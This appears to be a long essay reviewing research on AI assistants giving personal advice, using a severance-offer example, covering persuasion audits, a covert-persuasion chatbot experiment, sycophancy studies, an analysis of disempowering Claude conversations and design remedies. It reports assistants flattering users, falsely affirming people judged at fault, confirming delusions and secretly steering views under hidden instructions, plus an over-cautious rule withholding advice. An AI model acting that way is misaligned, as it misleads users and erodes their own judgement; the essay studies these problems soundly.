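The team took the ten most upvoted suitable posts from each of four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of complicated topics, and turned each post into a one-sentence question. They used a model to simulate the user, who asked the question and continued the conversation in one of 15 styles, such as venting, arguing or asking for facts. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 gave the advice, either with minimal instructions or with instructions to be as persuasive as possible. The combinations of 40 questions, 15 styles, five models and two sets of instructions produced 6,000 conversations.

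Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the replies using an existing list of 40 persuasive techniques. Two human annotators had already labelled 53 replies as a standard for choosing the labelling model. The annotators agreed well when every label was weighted equally (a kappa of 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but only moderately when every technique was weighted equally (0.60), so the figures for rare techniques are less reliable.

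Of the 7,657 AI replies that nobody had asked to be persuasive, 7,654 contained at least one persuasive technique. Of 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts, 63.4% contained at least one.

### Does giving a reason count as persuasion?

That near-perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the audit counts giving reasons as persuasion. The most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 68.9% of the AI replies, and joint deliberation requires an adviser to give reasons. A solicitor who explained to the employee why her deadline might not be lawful would be making a logical appeal. A solicitor who only said "sign it" might use no technique, but that would be closer to Hobbes's command than to counsel. Poungpeth and colleagues also warn that a message can contain a technique without being persuasive.

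Length could also produce much of the gap between the models and Reddit. Suppose any passage as long as a typical Reddit comment has a 63.4% chance of containing a technique, whoever wrote it. If passages were independent, a reply five times as long would contain at least one technique with probability 1 − 0.366⁵, or 99.3%, and a reply eight times as long would do so with probability 99.97%. Real passages are not independent, and the true ratio of lengths may differ, but the share of replies containing at least one technique can approach 100% through length alone, even if techniques are no more frequent per passage.

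Reddit is a doubtful standard for good advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 50 requests for help with self-discipline and showed four replies to each to teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and other people who give advice at work. Two were popular Reddit comments, including the top-rated one, and the others came from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters, who didn't know the sources, ranked the models' replies higher, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. They judged the advice only by reading it, and nobody followed it. Still, it would be odd to use the less preferred advice as the benchmark for restraint.

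The mix of techniques is more informative than the count. A few figures in the table below are approximate because they are calculated from the differences reported in the audit.

| Technique | Ordinary AI replies | Reddit comments | AI told to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 22.6% | 77.4% |
| Framing (presenting a matter so that some aspects stand out) | 34.3% | about 5% | about 53% |
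| Reflective thinking (inviting the user to think the matter through) | about 21% | about 3% | 3.7% |

The models' use of logical appeals hardly changed when they were told to persuade, but they used framing much more often and almost stopped inviting users to think. By that measure, their ordinary replies were more deliberative than both their deliberately persuasive ones and the Reddit comments. The commenters relied more than the models on negative emotion and personal testimony, and occasionally used time pressure and threats. The models almost never used time pressure or threats, which most clearly limit a person's freedom to check or refuse advice.

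Framing in a third of ordinary replies is harder to excuse. An assistant frames the severance offer whether it calls it "eight weeks of guaranteed income" or "the price of your legal claims". Both descriptions are accurate, but a user who reads only one may not realise there is another.

The techniques models used varied considerably with the subject of the conversation. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall, and these replies also contained more affirmation and compliments. Qwen3 affirmed the user most often, and Claude Sonnet 4 cited evidence most often. The simulated user's manner made much less difference, as models used roughly the same mix of techniques whether the user was asking, arguing or correcting them. This does not show that models ignored objections, because a logical appeal can support a changed recommendation as well as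 an unchanged one.

An auditor checking for openness and selection would have to look at the recommendations. One way is to send an assistant the severance question several hundred times, changing one fact at a time, such as her savings, the reference or her dread of a dispute. If the recommendations change sensibly with the facts, the assistant is simply giving advice, but if it recommends negotiating in 95% of replies whatever her circumstances, it has a lean that her goals do not affect.

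No method based on transcripts of simulated users can measure influence, because the conversations involved no real person whose mind could change. Measuring influence requires an experiment with real people.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment in people's ordinary lives, randomly assigning 3,160 participants to three groups. The first group had a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second had the same chatbot without the secret instruction. The third also had the chatbot without that instruction, followed by a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

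Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts equal changes of 1 and 21 percentage points in the share of people taking a side. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

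The covert group's tiny average effect, 0.034, could come from weak arguments or from few chances to make them. The chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, and most people do not often discuss economic policy while asking for recipes or help with a spreadsheet. If only people who raised the topic could be influenced, and half the group raised it, the average effect among them would be 0.068. If only a tenth raised it, the effect would be 0.34, almost as much as in the open conversation.

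Secrecy and the amount of argument varied together in the experiment, so we cannot tell which of them made the covert chatbot weaker. This hardly matters for elections, because chatbots also lack the opportunity to argue about them in ordinary use, but it matters a great deal for advice. The employee raises the subject of her severance letter in her first message and may discuss nothing else for an hour. Her exposure to argument resembles that in the open conversation, but any steering would be hidden, as in the covert one.

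Even a one-point covert effect would violate the condition of visible selection, because the participants did not know which way the chatbot leaned.

### If AI cannot make people listen

The experiment bears on a dispute about whether AI's success in the contests carries over to the outside world. Felix Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that AI persuades people in experiments, but he calls this the "easy" part. He thinks it is harder to get people's attention, and harder still to change views they already hold. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 for each voter it wins over, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, once the cost of reaching people is included. A saving of between a quarter and about a half would help a campaign's budget but would hardly transform campaigning.

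In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found hardly any. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that, lost heavily, and did worse than the polls had predicted. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7% replied and that 10 to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is two or three people for every thousand contacted. Tadepalli adds that covert propaganda campaigns using ChatGPT have mostly failed to find an audience, and that some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

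The text-message figures are the most useful part of this evidence because they come from attempts at conversation. The election result is much weaker evidence, because advertisements are not conversations and many things besides advertising decide an election. The polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in important races, so a one-point Republican gain from AI could have gone unnoticed.

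Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, also concludes that AI's advantage probably does not extend to the world at large, but stresses how little anyone knows. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention and making a topic unpleasant to think about, as well as winning arguments. On that definition, a 14-minute contest between strangers tests only a small part of the skill. Hackenburg and colleagues found evidence for the other side of the dispute in their petition experiments, where conversations with AI led people to take real political action, though those participants too had agreed to talk.

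Each point in Tadepalli's explanation for the missing persuasion can be applied to advice. He argues that participants in experiments volunteer their attention to long, dense conversations, probably do not hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI as a source by default. He calls this persuasion in "easy mode" and contrasts it with the work of a canvasser, who has to keep people from closing the door.

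The employee meets all of those conditions. Nobody had to win her attention, she probably hasn't made up her mind, since she is asking, and she trusts the assistant enough to consult it. Most people in the trial of personal advice also said they had followed the chatbot's recommendations. The strongest reason for doubting that AI can swing elections therefore doesn't apply to her. Both writers were mainly discussing political persuasion, and Tadepalli says he is leaving other kinds aside.

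If anything protects her, it is that her assistant probably has no side. A campaign's chatbot is set up to win her support for a particular candidate. Her assistant is just as fluent and has her full attention, but its developer is unlikely to care whether she signs. If its errors and emphases pointed in all directions, they would do her some harm but wouldn't systematically steer everyone who asked. The remaining worry is that they might push everyone the same way.

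### A lean that nobody ordered

In an early test of writing assistants, *Co-writing with opinionated language models affects users' views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. The suggestions affected what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. This kind of influence is easy to miss because people accept a phrase here and there, and the finished argument appears under their name. If the employee had asked for help with an email to her manager, a draft beginning "I am happy to accept" might have influenced her more than a paragraph recommending acceptance.

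However, the researchers had given that assistant its opinion. Ordinary models pick up leanings from their training data and later adjustments, without anyone choosing a position on each question. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that separated the two cases by comparing three groups: people who had no conversation, people who talked to a model in its default state, and people who talked to a model instructed to argue for a side.

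Across the pooled conversations, talking to a model raised the odds that participants would take its side by 48% (95% interval 28 to 72), or by 3.5 percentage points on average. The clear effect came from the explicit instruction. Without it, models had no detectable influence, and the interval was narrow enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter, which is much stronger evidence than merely failing to detect an effect.

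It is also good news, within limits. Frantzi and colleagues' spoken conversations about feminism suggest that a model given a fixed opinion can influence people without trying to win them over. The natural leanings may have been too weak or inconsistent to have the same effect. A developer, or a company building on its model, could fix an opinion with one line of instructions that users never see.

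Natural leanings may also do the least harm in politics, because journalists and researchers test models for political bias and developers have strong reasons to keep them even-handed. Far fewer people would notice if an assistant habitually told employees to negotiate, couples to separate or patients to wait and see. Nobody has measured these habits as carefully, and the people who receive such advice might argue back less. Tomaino began the research on arguing with AI by asking whether AI's biases could become our own, and concluded that this depends partly on how much people resist.

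A slant in an assistant's advice can be too small for any user to notice and still affect many people, because so many consult the same few assistants. If 100,000 employees asked one assistant about severance offers, and its slant changed one decision in a hundred, then 1,000 people would have signed or refused because of it. Human advisers have slants too, but these differ from one adviser to another, so some cancel out. An employee can't detect such a small slant from her own conversation, but someone who sends the assistant the same question many times can.

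### Agreement on request

An assistant that slants its advice toward what the user already seems inclined to do causes a different problem. It praises her realism when she sounds ready to sign and her courage when she sounds ready to fight. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the person but not necessarily what the person said. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong", a model can flatter her by disagreeing and telling her she did what was right for her.

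In the most revealing test, described in the article's 2025 preprint, the models judged 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The team chose only posts where the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models told 51% of these posters that they were not at fault. The forum's votes can be mistaken, but it would be surprising if about half of these were.

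Another test used 6,560 statements about harmful or irresponsible actions. Among replies that explicitly approved or disapproved, the average endorsement rate was 47%. A typical model gave such a reply in 1,432 cases, or 22%, so roughly one reply in ten explicitly endorsed the action (0.47 × 0.22). The replies that took no explicit stand may not have been neutral, though. Suppose the employee writes, "My manager is lying to me, so how should I word my complaint?" An assistant that just drafts the complaint has gone along with her account of the manager.

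The preprint also reports two experiments on how flattery affects people. In one, 804 participants read about a quarrel that the person asking for advice had handled badly, and a reply that either affirmed this person or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 participants recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model for eight rounds. After these conversations, those who had used the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who had used the other model, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the imaginary quarrels. Participants' personality and attitudes towards AI made little difference to the effects.

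Neither of these experiments included people who had talked to no AI. The gap could arise because flattery made people less willing to give ground, because criticism made them more willing, or both. If the non-sycophantic model caused most of the gap, its influence needs as much scrutiny as the sycophantic model's, even though most readers will prefer its effect. The published article, which covers three experiments with 2,405 people, reports that a single sycophantic conversation reduced people's willingness to take responsibility.

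An adviser who would have approved of the opposite decision just as warmly has contributed no reasoning, and the user cannot tell this from the approval she receives. The agreement looks like respect for her judgement, and in one sense her judgement alone settles the matter, but joint deliberation requires both parties to reason. The sycophantic replies in the experiments were also less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view. A user can hardly weigh her sister's side of an argument if the adviser leaves it out, so this is a failure of selection as well as openness.

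Flattery also makes a second opinion less informative. Suppose the employee thinks there is an even chance that she is treating her manager fairly. She asks a candid friend, who approves of nine in ten people who are in the right and one in ten who are in the wrong. If the friend approves, the chance that she is right rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. If she instead asks an assistant that approves of nine in ten people who are right and 51% of those who are wrong, the latter being the rate for the models in the Reddit test, its approval raises the chance only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.51), or 64%. If she trusts the assistant's approval as much as the friend's, she will be 90% confident when she should be 64% confident.

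Sycophancy is hard to correct because people like being agreed with. In both experiments in the preprint, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were more willing to return to it. Training models on users' ratings will therefore tend to make them more sycophantic unless developers deliberately counteract it. Newer models do not always please people more. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison, professional advice-givers preferred GPT-4o to the later GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, where GPT-5 did slightly better.

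Preferring a warmer reply is reasonable, since kindness can help a frightened person deliberate. But an assistant can be kind about the employee's situation without approving of her plan, and only the approval needs to depend on reasons.

### Conversations in which users hand over judgement

Experiments and simulated users cannot show how often things go badly wrong in real use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude that took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

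They looked for what they call situational disempowerment, the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Because a transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, on a four-step scale from none to severe.

| Kind of potential | Moderate | Severe | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
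|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms questionable beliefs or gives biased information | It confirms delusions or invents information | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user regularly asks it to judge right and wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to it | None detected |
| Distorted actions | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.018% |

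To protect privacy, models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. On a test set, more than 95% of these ratings were within one step of human ratings. That is a lenient standard on a scale with only four steps, since it counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement. The first filter also wrongly discarded a little over 10% of the relevant conversations.

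Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. If the 0.076% rate applied to an assistant with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential for distorted beliefs.

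About 40% of the conversations behind these averages were about programming, which carried very little risk. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health and wellness. The pattern is therefore common enough to matter to ordinary users on the subjects where people most often want personal advice.

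Distorted beliefs came most often from sycophantic validation, rather than from invented facts. The second most frequent mechanism was false precision, in which the assistant gave exact answers to questions that nobody could answer, most commonly about what another person was thinking. For example, a user describes her boyfriend, mother or manager, and the assistant, having heard only her side, declares that person a narcissist. In the worst cases, the assistant agreed over dozens of messages that relatives and intelligence services were persecuting the user. Users were seldom passive, and most often they sought out the distortion and built on it. The distortion usually grew as the conversation went on.

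Distorted actions were closer to what most people imagine as an AI directing someone. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to someone they were attracted to, and received complete messages with emojis and instructions about how many hours to wait before sending them. They appeared to send the messages with few or no changes, then came back for the next one. Some users later regretted messages the AI had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". The employee could similarly paste in each of her manager's replies and send whatever the assistant wrote back, and her negotiation might go very well without her making any of the decisions.

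Sharma and colleagues would not necessarily call that disempowerment. They distinguish it from deference, since people often defer to doctors for good reasons, and focus on whether the user ends up with false beliefs or acts against her values. Joint deliberation is a more demanding standard because it requires the user to weigh the reasons. A user who copies good advice that suits her perfectly has not done this, but she is not disempowered in their sense. Their disempowerment rates therefore cannot serve as an estimate of how often assistants direct people.

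They may also underestimate actual harm. The signs of it were mostly expressions of regret or reports of acting on a false belief, which appear only if the user returns to the conversation. Someone who sends a message, loses a friend and never mentions it to Claude counts as unharmed. Finding no cases of distorted value judgement is particularly weak evidence that none occurred, since a person whose values have shifted may feel no regret.

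It is unclear whether the problem is growing. In conversations that users had submitted feedback on, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out at about that time, but the team do not attribute the rise to any model. The people who chose to leave feedback may also have changed, or users may have come to trust AI with more.

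The same feedback showed that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. The team also used artificial requests to test a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to disempower. As with sycophancy, a company that trains on approval may be rewarding the behaviour it wants to remove. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that many people may instead want to hand over some of their decisions.

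A rater would probably score the employee's conversation "none" or "mild". She asks once, about one decision, and she doesn't call the assistant her master or say that she can't cope without it. If the assistant didn't mention that she could ask for more time, and she signed the next morning without ever learning this, a rater would find no regret, delusion or sign of dependence in the transcript.

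## Restoring the user's part in the decision

The assistant could have given the employee the missing option by adding one sentence to its reply, saying that she could ask for more time. Most remedies are similarly small. They follow roughly the order of a conversation, from the assistant's opening question to the user taking the advice to someone else.

Most experiments on remedies measure appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. People over-rely when they accept incorrect advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. Measuring this requires tasks with right answers, and whether to take eight weeks' pay doesn't have one. A remedy that helps people catch an AI's errors should help the employee with the facts but may do little to help her work out what she wants.

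### Asking before advising

An assistant can start by asking the user what she hopes to get out of the situation and which way she is leaning. Her answer to the first question sets the goals the advice should serve. The second question gives her a chance to think of her own reasons before reading the assistant's.

Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) lists them among remedies that get users to consider the evidence for themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran the best-known test in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to swap ingredients in meals to cut carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click to get it. These designs reduced over-reliance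 compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard.

A wrong suggestion can leave people worse off than no suggestion, which is a good reason to let them think first. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay people on decisions about tutoring. On cases where the AI gave a wrong label and no explanation, the tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the lay people 75.5%, so expertise protected the tutors only a little. People who saw no suggestion did significantly better on these cases.

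*First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites a finding by Li and colleagues that explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes.

Asking for a first view can also make people cling to it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites evidence that people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI. Some savers in the South Korean pension experiment may have clung to their first portfolio in the same way. Asking the employee which way she leans is probably better than asking for her decision. The more she tells the adviser about her fears in answering its questions, the more material it has for persuading her. Ellmann saw this problem in client-centred lawyers.

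### Saying less at a time

The debaters in the persuasion contest caught up with the AI once the researchers limited its replies to the debaters' own length and pace. A shorter, slower reply therefore puts less pressure on the user and gives her fewer claims to check. But the experiment measured persuasion, not whether people decide better after a short reply.

Short answers make it harder for the user to see what the assistant has left out. A 55-word answer about the severance letter has room for perhaps three points. "Sign it, because lawsuits are slow and you need the reference" is brief, but it hides more from the user than a long reply would. The assistant can shorten its answer better by naming every serious option in a few words each and developing only the one she asks about.

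A bad delay is easier to arrange than a good one. A thirty-second wait is irritating and too short for anyone to call a friend. The employee has ten days to reply, so she has time for a more useful delay of a night or a weekend. The assistant can suggest this in one line.

### Questions, and the case for the other option

An assistant can also put its reasoning as a question. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry et al., 2023) tested this with 204 people, who judged whether statements on divisive social issues were logically sound. Some received the AI's explanation of the flaw, and others received the same point as a question. People spotted more of the flawed statements with questions than with explanations or no feedback, even though the AI's explanations were always right.

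In that task, people had everything they needed to find the answer. The employee does not, and questions cannot draw out a rule of employment law she has never heard of. Questions are better suited to the part of the decision she knows best. Asking "What would you do if the firm said no?" might reveal that she would sign anyway, which is important for an adviser to know. Such questions also support mutual openness, because her answer can change the recommendation.

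An adviser who asks questions instead of making a recommendation still influences the decision. Simon refused to recommend anything to Mrs. Jones but seems to have steered her anyway. An assistant could do the same by asking, "Could you live with yourself if they got away with this?" without technically giving advice. *Annie, Are You Okay?* reports that conversations can improve appropriate reliance compared with a fixed explanation, but can also produce over-reliance when the AI is wrong.

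Setting out the strongest case for the rejected option makes the assistant's selection of arguments more visible and gives the user something to weigh the recommendation against. In a classic study, *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston had students with strong views on the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. Asking the students whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result reduced their bias much more than asking them to be fair and unbiased, which did little. The students did this thinking themselves, so the study is more direct evidence for inviting users to argue for the rejected option than for having an assistant argue for it.

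An assistant can produce a good opposing case, since the models in the conspiracy experiments argued persuasively in both directions. But the user may follow whichever case comes last. Presenting both sides can also create false balance, as someone with appendicitis does not need a persuasive argument for delaying treatment. Both problems are smaller if the assistant says which way it leans, and how strongly, before giving the other side.

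### More reasons can mean more reliance

The evidence is discouraging for the obvious way to help people weigh advice, which is to explain it. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o. A quarter saw only that, while the others also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanation appeared word by word so that people would read it. Participants learned the right answer after each of 20 test cases.

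None of the explanations meaningfully changed accuracy, but they made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The extreme explanations also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so their effects may not come from the strength of the argument alone.

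Some arithmetic shows why more reliance did so little for accuracy. In a task with two options, let a be the AI's accuracy, r the share of its correct predictions that people accept, and w the share of its wrong predictions that they accept. Their own accuracy is then:

a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

Suppose that the AI is right 70% of the time, and that people accept 85% of its correct predictions and 65% of its wrong ones. They are then right 70% of the time, the same as if they had copied every prediction. If an explanation raises both acceptance rates by five points, their accuracy rises to only 72%. If a different remedy raised acceptance of correct predictions to 90% and cut acceptance of wrong ones to 40%, they would be right 81% of the time, more often than the AI. An adviser should want the second kind of change, which requires users to be able to tell good advice from bad.

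Stated confidence is more promising than a longer explanation. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which people made better decisions when they were given information about a prediction's uncertainty than when they were given the prediction alone. They also describe a study by Bo and colleagues (2025) that compared several ways to guide people's reliance on language models. Persistent disclaimers tended to improve appropriate reliance, while other interventions reduced over-reliance but took people longer. However, a model can state high confidence without good reason, so a stated 90% helps the employee only if such answers turn out to be right about nine times in ten.

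Sources let a user check the advice, provided that she can find the relevant passage quickly. If she is asking about her bonus, "See clause 4, which covers your bonus" is likely to be more useful than a link to a statute. In *AI Knows Best?*, however, highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect on over-reliance. Even a perfect source does not help a user who would rather not look at it. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, notes that people may over-rely on AI partly because they want to avoid responsibility for a decision.

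### A second adviser

Hobbes's advice to hear counsellors separately is now easy to follow. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) examines the effects of consulting several AIs at once. Participants made 50 decisions with advice from a panel of AIs, and the researchers measured accuracy and how often people followed the panel's majority. As its title suggests, a gain in accuracy has to be weighed against the pressure to conform.

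The value of a second opinion depends on whether the two advisers make the same mistakes. Suppose two assistants each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and the employee asks both whether her ten-day deadline is lawful.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| When the first is wrong, the second is wrong | 20% of the time | 60% of the time |
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
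| Both wrong | 4% | 12% |
| They disagree | 32% | 16% |
| Chance that they are right if they agree | 94% | 86% |

If the two assistants share errors, their agreement is less reassuring and she gets a warning half as often. Some shared errors are likely because assistants learn from much of the same text. She can avoid adding to them by pasting the letter into the second assistant without including the first one's answer or revealing which answer she hopes for. If the two disagree about a fact, it is worth a phone call to check.

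The best evidence for combining these steps comes from medicine. Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the options and their likely results and ask what the patient values. In a 2024 Cochrane review, Stacey and colleagues pooled 209 trials and found that patients with an aid scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point knowledge scale than patients given usual care, and were more likely to choose the option that matched their values. Experts had prepared and checked these aids in advance, and every patient facing the same decision got the same one. An assistant writes its reply on the spot, so the trials are evidence for this way of organising advice, but not for the accuracy of an assistant's advice.

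### One letter, two replies

Each of the two columns below is a complete reply to the employee. She has already mentioned her savings, the reference and her dread of a lawsuit.

| Directing reply | Deliberative reply | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| I'm sorry, this is a stressful spot to be in. You're right not to just accept it. | I'm sorry. I'm going by three things you told me: your savings will last four months, you need a good reference, and a lawsuit would make you ill. Tell me if any of that has changed. | The second reply states the personal facts it relies on. The first praises a view she has not expressed. |
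| You should negotiate. Eight weeks is often an opening offer, and many employers expect people to ask for more. | I lean towards asking for more before you sign, because a polite request is a long way from a lawsuit. I'm fairly sure of that, but I can't tell how your firm will react. | Both recommend the same thing. The second ties it to her aims and gives its confidence. |
| Signing now would mean giving up your claims for very little. | The best case for signing now is that it's certain, it's over, and you keep your manager's goodwill while you need the reference. | The first gives only the cost of the rejected option. |
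| You only have ten days, so it's best to move today. | You can also ask for more time. If you're 40 or over, federal law generally gives you at least 21 days to consider a release of age-discrimination claims. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's website explains the rule. | The first uses the deadline as pressure. The second questions it and says where to check. |
| Here's an email you can send to your manager now. | I haven't looked at whether you have a claim worth pursuing, because I don't know why they let you go. Which matters more to you, the money or the reference? | The first moves her straight to action. The second names what it left out and asks for what it needs. |

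The directing reply contains nothing false, so a fact-check would find little wrong with it, and few users would complain. It might serve her well, since asking for more is probably sensible. But if she is 52, it has rushed her into overlooking a right that could have given her another 11 days.

The deliberative reply is longer, which makes it somewhat more persuasive. Most of the added text covers the other option, the gaps and how to check the advice. The reply could still mislead her if the legal rule were wrong. Its tone would not protect her from that error, but she could check the rule against the named source. The reply also takes some effort on her part, because she has to answer a question before she gets a draft.

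### Users who want to be told

The five conditions require an adviser that favors an option to say so. Withholding a recommendation can do real harm, as it did to Oscar Boria, whose lawyer never gave him an opinion on the plea offer. The deliberative approach could be criticized for giving a long discussion to exhausted people who want a clear answer. That criticism would be fair if the adviser withheld a recommendation, but the reply above states one in its second paragraph.

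An older OpenAI rule shows how caution can go wrong. In the October 2025 version of its rules for models, OpenAI (2025) wanted them to provide information on legal, medical and financial matters without giving definitive advice better left to a licensed professional. In its example, a user asks whether to buy a certain company's stock. The approved reply declines to give direct financial advice, says that most people do better with broad index funds, offers to set out the case for and against, and asks what drew the user to the stock. Most of this helps the user deliberate, but the sentence about index funds is effectively advice, and the disclaimer before it makes that advice harder to challenge.

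In an emergency, the assistant should say what to do before it explains why, and it doesn't need to ask about the user's aims. If a woman writes that one side of her father's face has dropped and his speech is slurred, the reply should begin by telling her to call an ambulance. The same sentence can give the reason, that he may be having a stroke, and she can weigh the rest later. She loses little by being told directly, because almost everyone in her place wants the same outcome and delay could prevent it. The severance offer is different because people want different things from it and the employee has ten days.

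Some users have time to decide but would rather not, as Ingelfinger felt about his cancer treatment. An assistant can respect this wish by giving its verdict, the main reason for it and the one fact that would reverse it. The assistant is then directing the user, but she has knowingly chosen this and can take the decision back at any point. The case for deciding on her behalf is weaker when she hands over every decision for months, because her own judgement declines and she becomes less able to take decisions back. Few of the regular users whom Cheng and colleagues surveyed leaned towards being given answers, so an assistant should not assume from one abrupt question that a user wants it to decide.

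### What stands behind a human adviser

A good reply depends on the adviser's willingness to give one, but clients of human professionals do not have to rely on that alone. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most US states have adopted in some form, require a lawyer to give candid advice and to explain a matter well enough for the client to make an informed decision. Under these rules, the client also decides whether to settle.

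| Safeguard | For a lawyer or doctor | For a general AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | A legal duty to put the client or patient first | Company policy, within limits that the company sets |
| Candour | A professional duty that a disciplinary body can enforce | Published honesty rules that users cannot enforce |
| Conflicts of interest | The adviser must disclose many of them, and refuse some work altogether | Consumer law on hidden advertising covers part of the problem |
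| Licensing | Exams, and the risk of losing the right to practise | No close counterpart; a developer can retrain or withdraw a model |
| Liability | Negligent advice can lead to damages | Courts are still settling when a provider must pay |
| Second opinion | Slow and often expensive | Fast and cheap, though the errors may overlap |

Assistants do better than professionals only in the last row. The row about conflicts matters most for selection. If the employee's former firm paid for her lawyer, she would want to know, and the lawyer would have to tell her. If the firm gave her free access to a "career transition assistant" built on a well-known model, she might never wonder who wrote its instructions.

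Professional safeguards also have limits. Both of Mrs. Jones's lawyers were licensed, had professional duties and had no conflict of interest, but such safeguards protected neither her nor Hernando Williams.

### Providers as fiduciaries

In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Yale law professor Jack Balkin proposes extending some of these duties to technology companies. The law makes doctors and lawyers fiduciaries, with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, because clients must give them sensitive information and cannot judge or supervise their work. Balkin argues that users are in a similar position with companies that collect their data. He would place lighter duties on these companies than on doctors, letting them profit from the data but not use it to betray the people who trusted them with it. The proposal also has a constitutional purpose, because American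 courts let the state regulate what professionals say to their clients more closely than public speech.

Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that directors already owe duties to their company and its shareholders, and that the interests of a company that depends on targeted advertising constantly conflict with those of its users. A doctor who earned more the longer her patients stayed ill could likewise hardly be loyal to them. Khan and Pozen also worried that a vague duty of loyalty would make dominant companies look trustworthy and distract from stronger measures, such as limits on their market power. Balkin answers the first point by arguing that shareholders' interests do not entitle a company to break the law, so a legal duty to users would take priority over them.

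The debate was mainly about social networks and search engines, but Balkin's analogy fits assistants better. An employee with a severance letter describes her problem to an assistant, asks what to do and relies on the reply, much as she would with a lawyer. The objection about business models has less force against a provider funded by subscriptions than against one funded by advertising, though subscriptions also reward a provider for being agreeable.

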